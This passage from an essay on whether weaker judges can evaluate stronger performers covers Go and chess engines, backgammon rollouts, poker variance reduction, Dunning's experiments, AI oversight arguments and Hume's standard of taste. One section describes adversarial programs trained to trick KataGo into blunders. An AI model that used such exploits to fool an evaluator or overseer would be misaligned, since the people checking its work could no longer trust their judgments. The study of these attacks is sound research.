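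Baker and Fan were writing on DeepMind's website and had a reason to play up the company's influence, but the fashion lasted. Redmond later noted in the American Go E-Journal that the opening techniques of AlphaGo Zero, a successor, had become popular with young professionals. Another of the journal's reports, *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries*, describes a new move from one of the Master games that has since become White's standard choice in a common opening.

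### Did professionals play better afterwards?

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for the effect in 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They took the first 60 moves of each game and used KataGo to judge them. For every position the engine chose its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. A move's quality score was

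100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move),

so a move that KataGo thought as good as its own scored 100%.

To the researchers' surprise, the quality of play had stayed almost flat for 66 years. It then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the collection. That move tends to come later as the collection grows, but it came earlier after AlphaGo.

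Novel moves also got better. Before AlphaGo, they scored about 0.61 percentage points below other moves when the researchers controlled for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the score of novel moves rose by about 1.11 points and that of other moves by 0.60, so the gap shrank to less than a tenth of a point. These amounts are small per move, but they can add up over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60.

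Shin and colleagues found evidence that players had not just memorized what engines recommended. Human moves had improved even when the researchers excluded the roughly 40% that matched KataGo's choice. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 about 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, and it rose in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's line. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games that an engine had played against itself, dated just before AlphaGo's win. If players had been copying novelties from engines, many of their "new" moves would now have counted as old, but the trend hardly changed.

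Memorization therefore can't explain all of the improvement. It is less clear that the players improved by any standard other than KataGo's. Many of them had been studying with engines, and if engines overrate the same moves, a player who adopts those moves gets a higher score. Results of games between professionals can't rule this out, because wins and losses still balance when everyone improves together. The study also compares periods and did not record which players used engines, so it shows that the change followed AlphaGo but doesn't prove how AlphaGo caused it.

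### Beating KataGo without playing well

KataGo turned out to have a serious weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat it, and these won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The programs did not play Go well and won by luring KataGo into blunders, yet the Elo formula would rate a player who scores 97% against an opponent about 600 points above that opponent.

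The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could learn it and consistently beat such programs without computer help during the game. Training KataGo to defend itself did not remove the underlying weakness.

A long winning record therefore shows how a program does against the kind of opponent it has faced. The professionals who lost to Master were trying to play good Go, which may be a poor way to find a Go program's weaknesses. KataGo is still a strong player despite the attack, which also has little effect on the averages in Shin and colleagues' study, since professionals trying to play well probably seldom reach the positions it exploits. There is more reason to be cautious about deferring to an engine on a single strange position, because a judge who can't confirm the engine's verdict also can't tell whether it is blundering.

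### The backgammon champion who lost to a weaker program

In backgammon, two players roll dice to race their pieces around a board. Either player may offer to double the stakes, and the other must accept or give up the game. On July 15, 1979, in Monte Carlo, the new world champion, Luigi Villa, played a $5,000 exhibition match against BKG 9.8, a program by the computer scientist Hans Berliner. The program won 7–1. According to Berliner (1980), in *Computer Backgammon*, it was the first program to beat a world champion at any board or card game, and the experts watching applauded one of its plays in the last game.

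Berliner's technical account, *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (1980), says that Villa was "certainly the better player" than his program, BKG. The match was played to seven points, and Berliner thought a good intermediate player would have about one chance in three of beating a world-class opponent in such a match. An equal of the champion would have one chance in two. A win is therefore only one and a half times as likely from the champion's equal as from a good intermediate player, so it is weak evidence that BKG was the champion's equal.

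The program had also been lucky with the dice, and Berliner admitted in Bishop's *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ* that nobody beats a champion so heavily without some luck. Villa may not have taken his opponent seriously at first, because the program played from inside a robot that rolled about, talked and bumped into things.

Berliner reached his verdict by going through the moves. Villa had made no serious errors, while BKG had made two that could have hurt it badly. Berliner then gave the program the 80 positions in which Villa had had a real choice. It chose Villa's move in 51 of them. Of its other 29 choices, one was clearly better than Villa's and seven were clearly worse. Berliner admitted that judging the remaining 21 would take better players than himself.

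He also wrote that without competitions to test programs, people would have to rely on expert testimony, which he considered clearly less desirable. In this case, however, the testimony was more accurate. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, later estimated that BKG would have lost an average of 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against world-class players.

### Playing a position thousands of times

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the first program to approach the best humans at backgammon. TD-Gammon was a neural network that estimated a position's equity, which is its expected result in points. It learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. It adjusted each estimate toward the one it made a move later, and the last estimate toward the actual result.

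Gerald Tesauro tested three versions against leading players.

| Version | Games | Net result for TD-Gammon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | −13 points |
| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | −7 points |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 point |

Robertie, the opponent in the last series, moved ahead only in the final game. He judged that the program was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the world's best. Forty games could not have shown this, because if the result of one game has a standard deviation of two points, the average over 40 games has a standard error of about 0.32 points. That is more than the gap Robertie saw between the program's first version and world-class humans. He must have relied mainly on the quality of the program's moves.

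Experts could check those moves with a rollout. To compare play A with play B, a program sets up the position after A and plays both sides to the end of the game thousands of times, with new dice rolls each time. It then does the same for B. Players take the play with the better average result to be correct, and the difference between the averages shows how many points the worse play gives up.

Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, explained the pitfalls of rollouts in GammOnLine (2000), starting with noise. In his first rollouts, in the early 1990s, he tried every opening play 1,296 times, and for a roll of 4-2 the computer ranked an inferior play slightly above the accepted one. The order reversed when he ran more than 5,000 trials. He later suggested about 10,000 trials for a safe comparison, which gives each average a standard error of 0.02 points if the standard deviation is two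 points.

More trials do not reduce bias, which arises when the program consistently misplays a type of position. Woolsey compared rollouts by a commercial program, Expert Backgammon, with rollouts by a program he had written himself, and in some simple positions they differed by a tenth of a point. One had to be wrong, but he could not easily find the error. Rollouts are more reliable for comparing two plays than for estimating the value of a single position. If the plays lead to similar positions, the program makes similar mistakes after both, and much of the error cancels.

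This is why a mediocre player can be a good judge of backgammon. Tesauro reports that Expert Backgammon did not play at expert level, yet experts found that its rollouts could settle most ordinary choices between moves. The program only had to play the resulting games competently enough, and without favouring one side, for the better move to have the better average result, so it did not need to recognize that move at sight.

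Rollouts overturned some firm opinions. For 30 years nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 with a risky advance called slotting. In 1992 Robertie published a TD-Gammon rollout in which "splitting" the two rearmost pieces did better. A few top players tried it and won tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from competition. Another rollout tested a move that Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, had made in the final of a major tournament in 1988 and that three world-class commentators, including Robertie, had approved. TD-Gammon rated another move higher, one that hardly any good human would have considered, and its rollout put the difference at nearly a tenth of a point. Most experts accepted that the program must be right.

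Woolsey was less certain about slotting. He pointed out that the rollouts gave splitting only a slight edge, and that slotting leads more often to "back games", a type of position that programs handled badly. If the programs were losing points through errors there, slotting might be the better play. He wondered more generally whether programs recommended certain styles because they played those styles well.

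Still, the method became the standard. By 1995 experts trusted TD-Gammon's rollouts "virtually all the time", in Tesauro's words, and measured a player's errors by how many points each one lost in a rollout. A later program, Snowie, could analyse every move of a match. The winner of a match can now learn afterwards that the loser played better, as Berliner had concluded about Villa with much cruder tools.

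In 1997 two of the world's best backgammon players, Nack Ballard and Mike Senkiewicz, each played 300 games for high stakes against the program Jellyfish. Ballard finished 58 points ahead and Senkiewicz 58 behind, so the program broke even overall. It took these 600 games to get good evidence that the program was as strong as the two players, and even they did not show that it was stronger.

### Subtracting the luck in poker

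Poker adds hidden cards to the luck of the deal. A player with a poor strategy can win a lot of money on a lucky card, and a few very large pots can outweigh thousands of small ones. In 2017, the program Libratus played four professionals at two-player poker from morning to evening for 20 days, with a prize pool of $200,000, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026). Much of that effort went into playing enough hands to distinguish skill from luck.

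The alternative is to make each hand more informative by estimating how much of the result came from luck and removing it. *AIVAT* (2016) introduced a method for doing this, which researchers used in 2019 to evaluate Pluribus, a program that played at tables with five humans.

Suppose a program and its opponent have put a total of $1,000 into a pot with one card to come, and the program has an 80% chance of winning. Its position is worth $800 on average. If it wins the $1,000, it has been lucky by $200, and if it gets nothing, it has been unlucky by $800. Subtracting the luck gives $800 in both cases, which removes the noise from that card.

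In most hands nobody knows the exact value of a position, so AIVAT uses an estimate from a *value function*. Each time a card falls, the correction is

value after the actual card − average value over all the cards that could have fallen,

with each card weighted by its known probability. The correction averages zero by construction, so it can't favour either side in the long run even if the value function is wrong. Say that a crude function puts the example at $900 after a good card and $100 after a bad one. The average is $740, so the corrected result is $840 after a win and $640 after a loss. Weighted by 80% and 20%, these still come to exactly $800. The bad estimates have left some noise, but the standard deviation has fallen from $400 to $80.

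AIVAT applies the same correction to the program's own decisions. Good poker programs often choose at random between betting and folding. Researchers who know the probabilities can remove the luck of that choice too, but they usually can't do this for human opponents, whose probabilities they don't know.

The opponents could not see the program's hand, so they would have acted the same way if it had held different cards. AIVAT can therefore also use each hand played to get information about many others. It computes what the program would have won or lost with each of the other hands it might have held, then averages these results, giving more weight to hands with which the program would have been likely to make the same bets.

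In tests, the method cut the standard deviation to about a third. The number of hands needed to establish an advantage grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the method needs about a tenth as many, or about 4,000 hands where raw winnings would take 40,000. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) found a similar reduction in standard deviation, 68%, over a million games that a simple program played against itself.

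Unlike a rollout, AIVAT does not depend on good play in the rest of the hand. A rollout by a program that misplays back games gives a biased answer, while a poor value function only makes AIVAT less efficient, provided that researchers choose the function before they see the results. They could even use the tested program's own valuations without biasing the average in its favour. This guarantee against bias, however, relies on researchers knowing the odds of every card and the probability of each action the program might take, and on every hand ending with an amount of money won or lost.

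## Can a judge recognize work better than their own?

A backgammon program of moderate strength can show which of two plays is better by playing the games out and counting the points. Someone judging a novel or a strategy usually has only their own opinion of what is good. Research on students grading logic tests suggests that such judges can't recognize the best work, but research on a chess engine that graded world champions' games suggests that a weak judge can still rank stronger performers roughly correctly.

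### Students marking logic tests

The psychologist David Dunning described the marking experiments in an interview, SmartPlanet's *Q&A*. His laboratory first tested people's logical reasoning. The same people then looked at other students' completed tests, which ranged from terrible to perfect, and estimated how many answers each student had got right. They easily spotted a student who got 4 out of 20, but on average they gave a student with a perfect 20 credit for only 12 or 13. Offering up to $50 for correct estimates made no difference.

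The interview doesn't give the number of participants or show how the estimates varied with the judges' own scores, and Dunning's *Vita* (2025) still lists a paper on the subject, "The Cassandra quandary", as in preparation. The figures are therefore less reliable than those of a published experiment. But Dunning's review of research on judging expertise, *On Identifying Human Capital* (2015), also concludes that most people fail to recognize genius in others.

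Dunning's explanation is that a judge assumes a correct answer is wrong when it differs from their own. In the simplest case, the judge uses their own answers as the key. A perfect performer then gets marks only on the questions the judge also got right, so a judge who would have scored 13 gives the perfect performer 13.

A little probability extends this to imperfect performers. Let *p* be the share of questions the performer gets right, *s* the share the judge gets right, and *n* the number of wrong options for each question. Assume that the two make their mistakes independently and that each wrong option is equally tempting. They agree when both are right or when both choose the same wrong option, so the performer's expected mark, as a share of the total, is

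*m* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*n*.

When *p* is 1, the second term disappears and *m* equals *s*, so judges who averaged 12 or 13 out of 20 themselves would give a perfect student 12 or 13. If each question has five options, *n* is 4. A student with 4 right out of 20 then has a *p* of 0.2, and *m* is also 0.2 whatever the judge's own score. That student has done no better than someone guessing at random, and random guesses match a fifth of any answer key, so good and bad judges would all mark the student at about 4.

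The formula reproduces both of Dunning's results, but people may not mark this way. Unsure judges might give everyone a mark near the middle. That would explain the low marks for perfect work, but such judges should also have overrated the student who scored 4.

Dunning also says that people agree about the worst performers but not about the best. The same model shows why. A judge who scored 13 gives a perfect student 13 and a student who scored 18 an average of 11.9. But in nearly a quarter of cases, the second student does at least as well as the first. This happens when both mistakes fall on questions the judge also got wrong, or when one does and matches the judge's wrong answer, making up for the mark lost on the other. A student can get more than 13 from this judge only by sharing some of the judge's mistakes, and one who gave all the same answers as the judge would get 20.

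Judges who knew how often they were wrong could allow for it. Someone who expects to score 13 should realize that a student who agrees with them on 13 questions might have a perfect score. Fortune (2023) reports that in an earlier logic test by Dunning and Justin Kruger, the bottom quarter averaged 10 out of 20 and the top quarter 17, and both groups guessed that they had got about 14. Yet people who admit to about six mistakes in total may still prefer their own answer each time they compare it with someone else's.

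### Are weaker judges worse at marking?

That logic test comes from Kruger and Dunning's 1999 paper *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, which made the "Dunning-Kruger effect" famous. In the paper's third study, students took a grammar test, and several weeks later 17 from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter came back to grade their peers' tests. The weaker students graded less accurately. After seeing the other tests, the top students rated their own standing higher, because they had assumed their peers knew as much as they did. The bottom students did not learn from the tests that they were behind.

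Critics have mostly disputed the claim about how people judge themselves. If people's guesses are only weakly related to their real scores, the lowest scorers will overestimate themselves and the highest will underestimate themselves, even if everyone has equally poor insight. This is regression to the mean, and because people generally think they are above average, the errors at the bottom are larger. *Primus inter pares effect in high schools* (Dizdarević, Leskovar and Vukovič, 2024) describes a related "noise-plus-bias" account, in which people at every level are equally bad at judging their relative standing, overestimating it on easy tasks and underestimating it on hard ones. The paper also reports that when researchers corrected for measurement error, the original pattern changed little.

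Another objection is that people get feedback in ordinary life but not in these experiments. Chess players get plenty of feedback, because their ratings change with their results. Yet in *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), Dunning cites a new study in which players still believed that their ratings understated their ability, by up to 180 points on average. Some may have been right, since an improving player's rating lags behind their ability, but it is unlikely that all were.

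The grading study is less exposed to these criticisms. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness*, which reviews the dispute, counts it as evidence against a purely statistical explanation. The tests the students graded had known scores, which did not depend on anyone's opinion of themselves. Luck on the first test would have put some students in the wrong group, but this would tend to narrow the difference between the groups. The study's weakness is its size, since 36 graders are too few to show precisely how much worse the weaker students were.

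People's mistakes are also less independent than the formula assumes. In a reply to critics in The Psychologist, Dunning gives the example of savings that grow to £265 over 20 years, which is what £100 becomes at 5% compound interest. Many people estimate £200 because they assume the money grows in a straight line, and they are confident because they are applying a theory. He argues that the effect is strongest where people hold such systematic misconceptions.

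A larger panel does not help against a shared misconception. In a 2025 talk printed by Patton and Dunning, Dunning describes asking Americans in which season the Earth is closest to the Sun. Only 15% correctly said winter, although on average people were about 80% sure of their answers. If 100 such people graded answers against their own, about 85 would reject the correct one, and a panel of 10,000 would reject it in the same proportion. Dunning uses this to explain why organizations that rely on the wisdom of crowds can be misled when too few people recognize the best idea.

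### A weak engine ranks the world champions

In *Computers choose* (2006), the computer scientists Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko set out to compare chess champions who had never played each other. They used the engine Crafty to evaluate more than 37,000 positions from the title matches of 14 world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz in 1886 to Vladimir Kramnik. In each position, Crafty searched 12 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) and evaluated both the champion's move and the move it rated best. The difference, in pawns, was the champion's loss on that move. They ranked the champions by average loss, leaving out the first 12 moves of each game and positions in which either side was more than two pawns ahead.

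José Raúl Capablanca, the third champion, had the lowest average loss. But he liked simple positions, where mistakes are easier to avoid. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex positions, Kramnik came first. Kramnik also had the best single match, with an average loss of 0.0903 pawns a move against Garry Kasparov in 2000.

Many readers objected that Crafty, rated about 2620, was weaker than many of the champions it was judging. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) tested whether this mattered by weakening Crafty further, repeating the analysis at every search depth from 2 to 12 plies. *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* reports that Capablanca, Max Euwe and Steinitz, whose scores stood out most, kept their places at every depth. The researchers also drew 100 random samples of 500 positions, and Capablanca had the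 best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth.

The next study, Guid and Bratko (2011), used the stronger engines Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. All three ranked Capablanca ahead of Euwe and Euwe ahead of Steinitz. A control group of more than 20,000 positions from the other champions fell between Capablanca and Euwe. A full ranking by Rybka 3 closely resembled Crafty's. The main differences were that Kasparov moved ahead of Anatoly Karpov and Bobby Fischer did considerably better.

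Individual evaluations were much less stable. Guid and Bratko show ten programs' evaluations of one position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca, all at a search depth of 12 plies. They range from +0.20 to −0.35 pawns, so the programs differed even on which side was better. The averages could agree because many of these errors cancelled out over thousands of moves.

Guid and Bratko used the formula for *m* given above to explain to their critics why a weak engine might rank strong players correctly. They imagined three players who find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and an engine that finds it 70% of the time, with ten inferior moves in each position. Judged by the engine, the players would score 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. These scores are all too low, but they rank the players correctly. A perfect player would score 70%, the rate at which the engine finds the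 best move, just as Dunning's perfect student got the score of an average judge.

The order is correct because *m* rises with *p* whenever *s* is greater than 1/(*n* + 1), the score of someone choosing at random. A judge even slightly better than chance will, on average, give higher marks to the better performer. Dunning asked his judges to score one short test, while Guid and Bratko used Crafty only to rank players, based on thousands of moves. Crafty could therefore underrate every champion and still rank them well.

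### What the chess critics objected to

In *Computer analysis of world champions*, Søren Riis (2006), a computer scientist and former competitive player, denied that Crafty was measuring quality at all. He pointed out that if the method were used on engines, the version of Crafty doing the judging would come first by definition, and much stronger engines would come lower because they chose different moves. The formula would give full marks to a player who shared all of Crafty's mistakes.

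Riis, who compared Crafty to a tone-deaf judge choosing the greatest composer, also found brilliant moves that Crafty had marked as mistakes. In a game against Nigel Short in 2001, Kasparov played a crushing bishop move that may have been the only way to win. At a search depth of 12 plies, Crafty scored it as an error of more than two pawns and did not rank it among the 20 best moves. Crafty also scored Fischer's rook capture against Bent Larsen as an error of 0.41 pawns, although according to Riis only that move led to a clear win.

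A few misjudged moves would not change the ranking much. Errors totaling two pawns over 1,000 moves add only 0.002 pawns to a player's average loss. But the ranking would be seriously distorted if Crafty regularly misjudged the kind of position that Kasparov aimed for and Capablanca avoided.

The later studies only partly answer this objection. If Capablanca had come first because he happened to play like Crafty, a different engine should have ranked him lower, and none did. But Shredder and Rybka worked in broadly the same way as Crafty, so if all three undervalued long-term attacking chances, their agreement would not reveal it. Goldman's warning about disciples who repeat their master's opinion also applies to engines that share a design.

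Kenneth Regan, Guy Haworth and Giuseppe Di Fatta, who compared several ways of using engines to measure human play, wrote in *Chess Performance Benchmarking* that Crafty's ability to rank players stronger than itself was counterintuitive and "needs to be justified". They added that some rankings changed with search depth, so the ranking at 12 plies had no special authority, though the places of the players at the extremes seemed well established. They also thought the method favoured quiet players over those who deliberately steered the game into difficult positions.

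How often a player agrees with an engine can be a misleading measure of how well they played. At a tournament in Montreal in 1979, Karpov shared first place with 12 points from 18 games, yet he chose Rybka 3's preferred move only 49.9% of the time, by far the lowest rate among the ten players. Regan's statistical model, which accounts for the alternatives in each position, predicted about 51% for a world-class player facing the same choices, compared with an average of 57.5% in recent championship games. Karpov's positions had been unusually hard, so his low rate did not mean he had played badly.

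Riis raised a problem that a stronger engine would not solve. With perfect play, every chess position is a win for one side or a draw. In a drawn position, all moves that keep the draw are equally good against a perfect opponent, but some are much more likely to make a human make a mistake, so the best move depends on who is playing. Regan and colleagues similarly wrote that champions play to beat their opponents, not to demonstrate perfect play.

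In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) preferred to judge players with an engine so far ahead of the best humans that it could be a "relatively omniscient" guide. Chess has such engines, but a critic who wanted a judge far better than the best novelist would face the original problem, because someone would have to recognize that judge.

### When more evidence helps

Both sides of the chess dispute could be right. Suppose one player's true average loss is 0.10 pawns a move and another's is 0.13. A weak engine measures each move's loss with noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 pawns, far more than the gap between the players.

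After *n* moves by each player, the measured gap has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/*n*). Over 100 moves each, this is about 0.07 pawns, more than twice the true gap of 0.03, so the engine's scores barely distinguish the players. Over 10,000 moves each, the error falls to 0.007 pawns and the gap is clear.

Now suppose the engine also underrates the better player's style, adding 0.04 pawns to that player's measured loss on each move. On average, it will measure a loss of 0.14 pawns for the better player and 0.13 for the weaker one, so analyzing more moves will make it more likely to rank the weaker player higher.

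| Moves by each player | Chance of the right order without bias | Chance of the right order with a bias of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 44% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

A bias of 0.04 pawns is not very large. Crafty would produce it by wrongly counting a two-pawn error against a player once every 50 moves, or about once every two games if a typical game has 25 moves to score.

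The example also suggests that small gaps in the champions' ranking may be noise. The 37,000 positions come to about 2,600 for each champion, so if Crafty's noise were as large as in the example, gaps of less than about 0.03 pawns would be within two standard errors. That would be consistent with Capablanca and Steinitz keeping their places while Karpov and Kasparov swapped. Guid and Bratko also measured the 2006 match between Kramnik and Veselin Topalov, in which Kramnik lost an average of 0.1220 pawns a move and Topalov 0.1328. With perhaps 300 scored moves each, that difference would be about a quarter of a standard error, which is no real evidence that Kramnik played better.

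Repeating a measurement can reveal noise, because the result changes from sample to sample. A stable bias skews every result the same way, so detecting it takes outside evidence, such as Karpov's 12 points in Montreal. A critic who consistently undervalues one style of fiction has no comparable results to check their verdicts against. David Hume proposed relying on critics who were practised and free from prejudice, but someone must then judge which critics qualify.

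### Is evaluating easier than producing?

Jan Leike, then leading alignment research at OpenAI, argued in the 2022 essay *Why I'm Optimistic About Our Alignment Approach* that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. If so, people could supervise AI systems whose work they could not do themselves. His everyday examples include choosing a smartphone, which is far easier than building one. He also cited computer science, where many problems in the class NP are believed to be hard to solve, though anyone given a solution can check it quickly.

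The AI researcher John Wentworth objected that people are often poor at evaluating even ordinary products. His example was the single-hose portable air conditioner, which cools the air in front of it but blows some of the room's air out of the window, so warm air leaks in from outside. A buyer who feels the cold air may give the machine a good review without learning that a two-hose model would have cooled the room better. Buyers can compare the qualities they notice, but a product can get thousands of favourable reviews despite a defect they don't know about.

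Computer scientists define NP as the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so the NP example doesn't show whether a strategy or a novel can be checked quickly too. Computer science also has cases where checking is harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will.

In Dunning's marking experiments, judging an answer seems to have been no easier than producing one. Judges who mark by their own answers have to solve each problem themselves, and they gain nothing from seeing someone else's solution. Seeing Kasparov's bishop move did not help the chess engine Crafty much either. The engine no longer had to find the move, but it still could not work out what would happen next.

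By contrast, an ordinary player who would never have found the computer's rook check in Zukertort's 1883 game can confirm it by playing out the mate. Evaluation is easier here because the judge has a test that does not depend on already knowing the answer. Leike's argument is strong for work that comes with such a test, and Wentworth's applies where judges have only their impressions. Supporters of debate between AI systems hope to give judges such a test in some of the cases where they now lack one, by having one system point out flaws in another's work.

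Judges who can't test a claim need to know enough to notice when it is wrong. In research that Patton and Dunning describe, one group of people saw a scientific claim, such as that pure alcohol contains more calories than fat, and another group saw its opposite. The percentages of each group who called their version true should add up to 100%, but they usually added up to much more, so people tended to believe whichever version they saw. In a related experiment, people who knew more science were somewhat better at recognizing true statements and much better at rejecting false ones.

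The same difficulty could arise with a long-range plan. An official who could never have written the plan may still notice that its budget doesn't add up or that it ignores a treaty. But if the plan passes those checks and rests on a wrong assumption about how a rival will behave, an official who shares the assumption won't see the error. A better plan that rejected the assumption would look mistaken to that official, even if it came with a correct argument, unless the argument changed their mind.

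## Why is lasting admiration taken as evidence of greatness?

Readers born two centuries after a book appeared may not share the assumptions that misled its first judges. This is one reason critics appeal to posterity and to the canon, the works that later generations of critics, schools and readers still treat as the best. Philosophers use the term "the test of time" for the claim that admiration lasting across generations is evidence of quality. Defenders of the claim think people keep admiring a work because it is good. Others suspect that people admire it largely because earlier generations praised, reprinted and taught it.

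### Hume's true judges

The best-known defence, *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, starts from two common opinions that seem to conflict. Hume grants that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who feels it, so no feeling about a poem can be false. But he also thinks it is as absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby level with John Milton as to think a molehill is as high as a mountain.

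Hume argues that human minds are built alike and that certain qualities naturally please them, but that most people are poorly equipped to feel that pleasure. A true judge needs delicacy, the ability to notice even faint qualities in a work. The judge also needs practice in the art, experience comparing many works, freedom from prejudice, and enough good sense to see how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose. Such people are rare, and Hume calls their joint verdict "the true standard of taste and beauty".

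Lasting admiration matters because it removes some of the same obstacles. A powerful friend can make a bad poet fashionable, and envy can hold back a good one, but foreigners and later generations have no stake in either. Hume points out that Homer pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier and was still admired in Paris and London in Hume's day. Hume also thought it absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison, but most modern critics prefer Bunyan, as Robson notes in *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*.

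### The key in the cask

Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine that everyone expects to be excellent. Both call it good, but one reports a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. The others laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The story is convincing because the key found in the cask is ground truth. Anyone can see it, including people who tasted nothing odd, and it does not depend on the kinsmen's opinion. A sensible onlooker who relied on agreement between experts might have trusted the kinsmen less because they reported different faults, but the key shows that both were right. Literature has no equivalent of emptying the cask to check whether a critic is right.

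The key also doesn't show that the traces of iron and leather made the wine worse, only that they were there. *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) identifies this as the gap in the parable, since a critic must both detect what is in a work and respond to it with the right kind of pleasure or displeasure.

Hume accepts that the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the cask and found the key, though harder to prove. In place of the key, he uses general rules drawn from works that have pleased people for a long time. A good critic shows a bad one a rule at work in an example where the bad critic already feels its effect, then shows that the same rule applies to the disputed work. If the bad critic had felt nothing in the disputed work, he has to admit that the fault is his own.

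Windsor imagines two visitors arguing over paintings by Caravaggio in the National Gallery in London. One points out that in *The Supper at Emmaus* a disciple's receding hand is too large. The other had missed this but accepts that it is a flaw. After several such cases, the second visitor has reason to think that the first sees more. But the rule about proportion would be useless for judging a cubist painting. This method of identifying the better judge also needs an example whose merit the weaker judge can already feel, so it doesn't work for a painting that succeeds in a way nobody has yet learned to enjoy.

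### Is the argument circular?

Critics have long accused Hume of arguing in a circle by defining good art as whatever good judges approve, and good judges as the people who approve good art. The objection is strongest for delicacy, because it is hard to see how observers could check for it without already knowing which qualities are beautiful. They can often tell whether someone reasons well or has a grudge against the author without consulting anyone's taste.

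Windsor replies that the test of time breaks the circle. Over many generations, ordinary readers establish that certain works please, with no special role for expert judges. Those works supply the rules used to identify people with delicate taste, who can then judge new works. This would give outsiders a test on what Nguyen calls a cognitive island, if the public's verdict really came first.

Caravaggio's reputation casts doubt on lasting admiration as evidence of greatness. He fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and regained his standing only in the early twentieth, and historians usually give much of the credit to one critic, Roberto Longhi. Windsor answers that Hume requires only that approval be lasting and general, whatever prompts it. This reply preserves the argument's logic but weakens the evidence, because the public's admiration is a poor check on Longhi's judgment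 if Longhi taught the public to admire Caravaggio.

There are other reasons to be cautious about treating lasting admiration as evidence of greatness. According to Mutter (2024), Rochelle Gurstein began *Written in Water*, her history of the "classic", hoping to find historical support for the idea, but she gave the finished book the subtitle *The Ephemeral Life of the Classic in Art*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* reports that many recent interpreters see a regress in Hume's argument, where earlier ones saw a circle. Hume can define good critics by the five traits without mentioning good art, but someone must then decide whether a critic's responses are delicate enough and the comparisons well chosen, and those are further value judgments.

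### Why should anyone else care?

The American philosopher Jerrold Levinson argued in a 2002 article, "Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem", that a harder question remains even if true judges exist and everyone can identify them. Why should a reader who is happy with thrillers, and who is not a true judge, give up books they enjoy for books that a different sort of person enjoys?

Levinson begins with the masterworks, which have pleased people across periods and cultures. Their lasting appeal suggests that they can give unusually rewarding experiences. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013) explains that, for Levinson, ideal critics are the people who can appreciate these works fully, and a work's artistic value consists in its capacity to reward such people. Their preferences are therefore a guide to which works are more rewarding, including newer ones. A thriller reader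 has a reason to follow these critics because they can probably recommend something better than what the reader currently reads. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* (mjzenz) similarly treats Hume's standard as a tool for predicting which works will please a person most.

This is a good reason for someone who can learn to enjoy what the critics enjoy, but a weak one for someone who never will, since they would give up real pleasures and get little in return. Levinson later worried that if all ideal critics have the same preferences, anyone who becomes one loses their distinctive taste. He replied that ideal critics could still have different favourites among works they ranked equally. Riggle doubts that such choices are enough to make a distinctive personality, but also doubts that anyone has an aesthetic reason to want one.

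The critics Levinson describes may also fail to recognize new kinds of excellence, because they earn their authority by appreciating existing masterworks. A chess player who understood every game played before 2017 would have been an excellent judge of human chess but might still have dismissed AlphaZero's edge-pawn advances. Similarly, a critic who fully appreciates Homer and Shakespeare may not recognize excellence of a kind that neither of them attempted.

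### What survival is evidence of

Anthony Savile's *The Test of Time* (1982) is the fullest modern defence of treating lasting admiration as evidence of greatness. According to a review in the London Review of Books, Savile defines survival without mentioning merit, then argues that survival gives people a reason to believe in merit. A work passes the test if it keeps people's attention for long enough "under an appropriate interpretation" and is, in Savile's term, embedded in the culture. To be embedded, it must hold the attention of people with a sharp eye for art, and for its own sake, rather than merely be preserved in a museum. Works can lose that attention as new forms replace old ones and people forget how to understand older works. Savile thinks depth and beauty best explain why some works keep it, because people always want to understand things and to find coherence in them.

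Savile's requirement of an "appropriate interpretation" is also demanding, because readers must keep to the best reading available when the work was new. The reviewer objects that this seems to exclude the Bible, which every age has reinterpreted. Robson objects that attention alone is the wrong thing to measure. Publishers still reprint the Victorian poet William McGonagall, more than a century after his death, because readers enjoy how bad his verses are. Robson therefore asks whether a particular judgment has lasted, such as that Dante is excellent or that McGonagall is dreadful.

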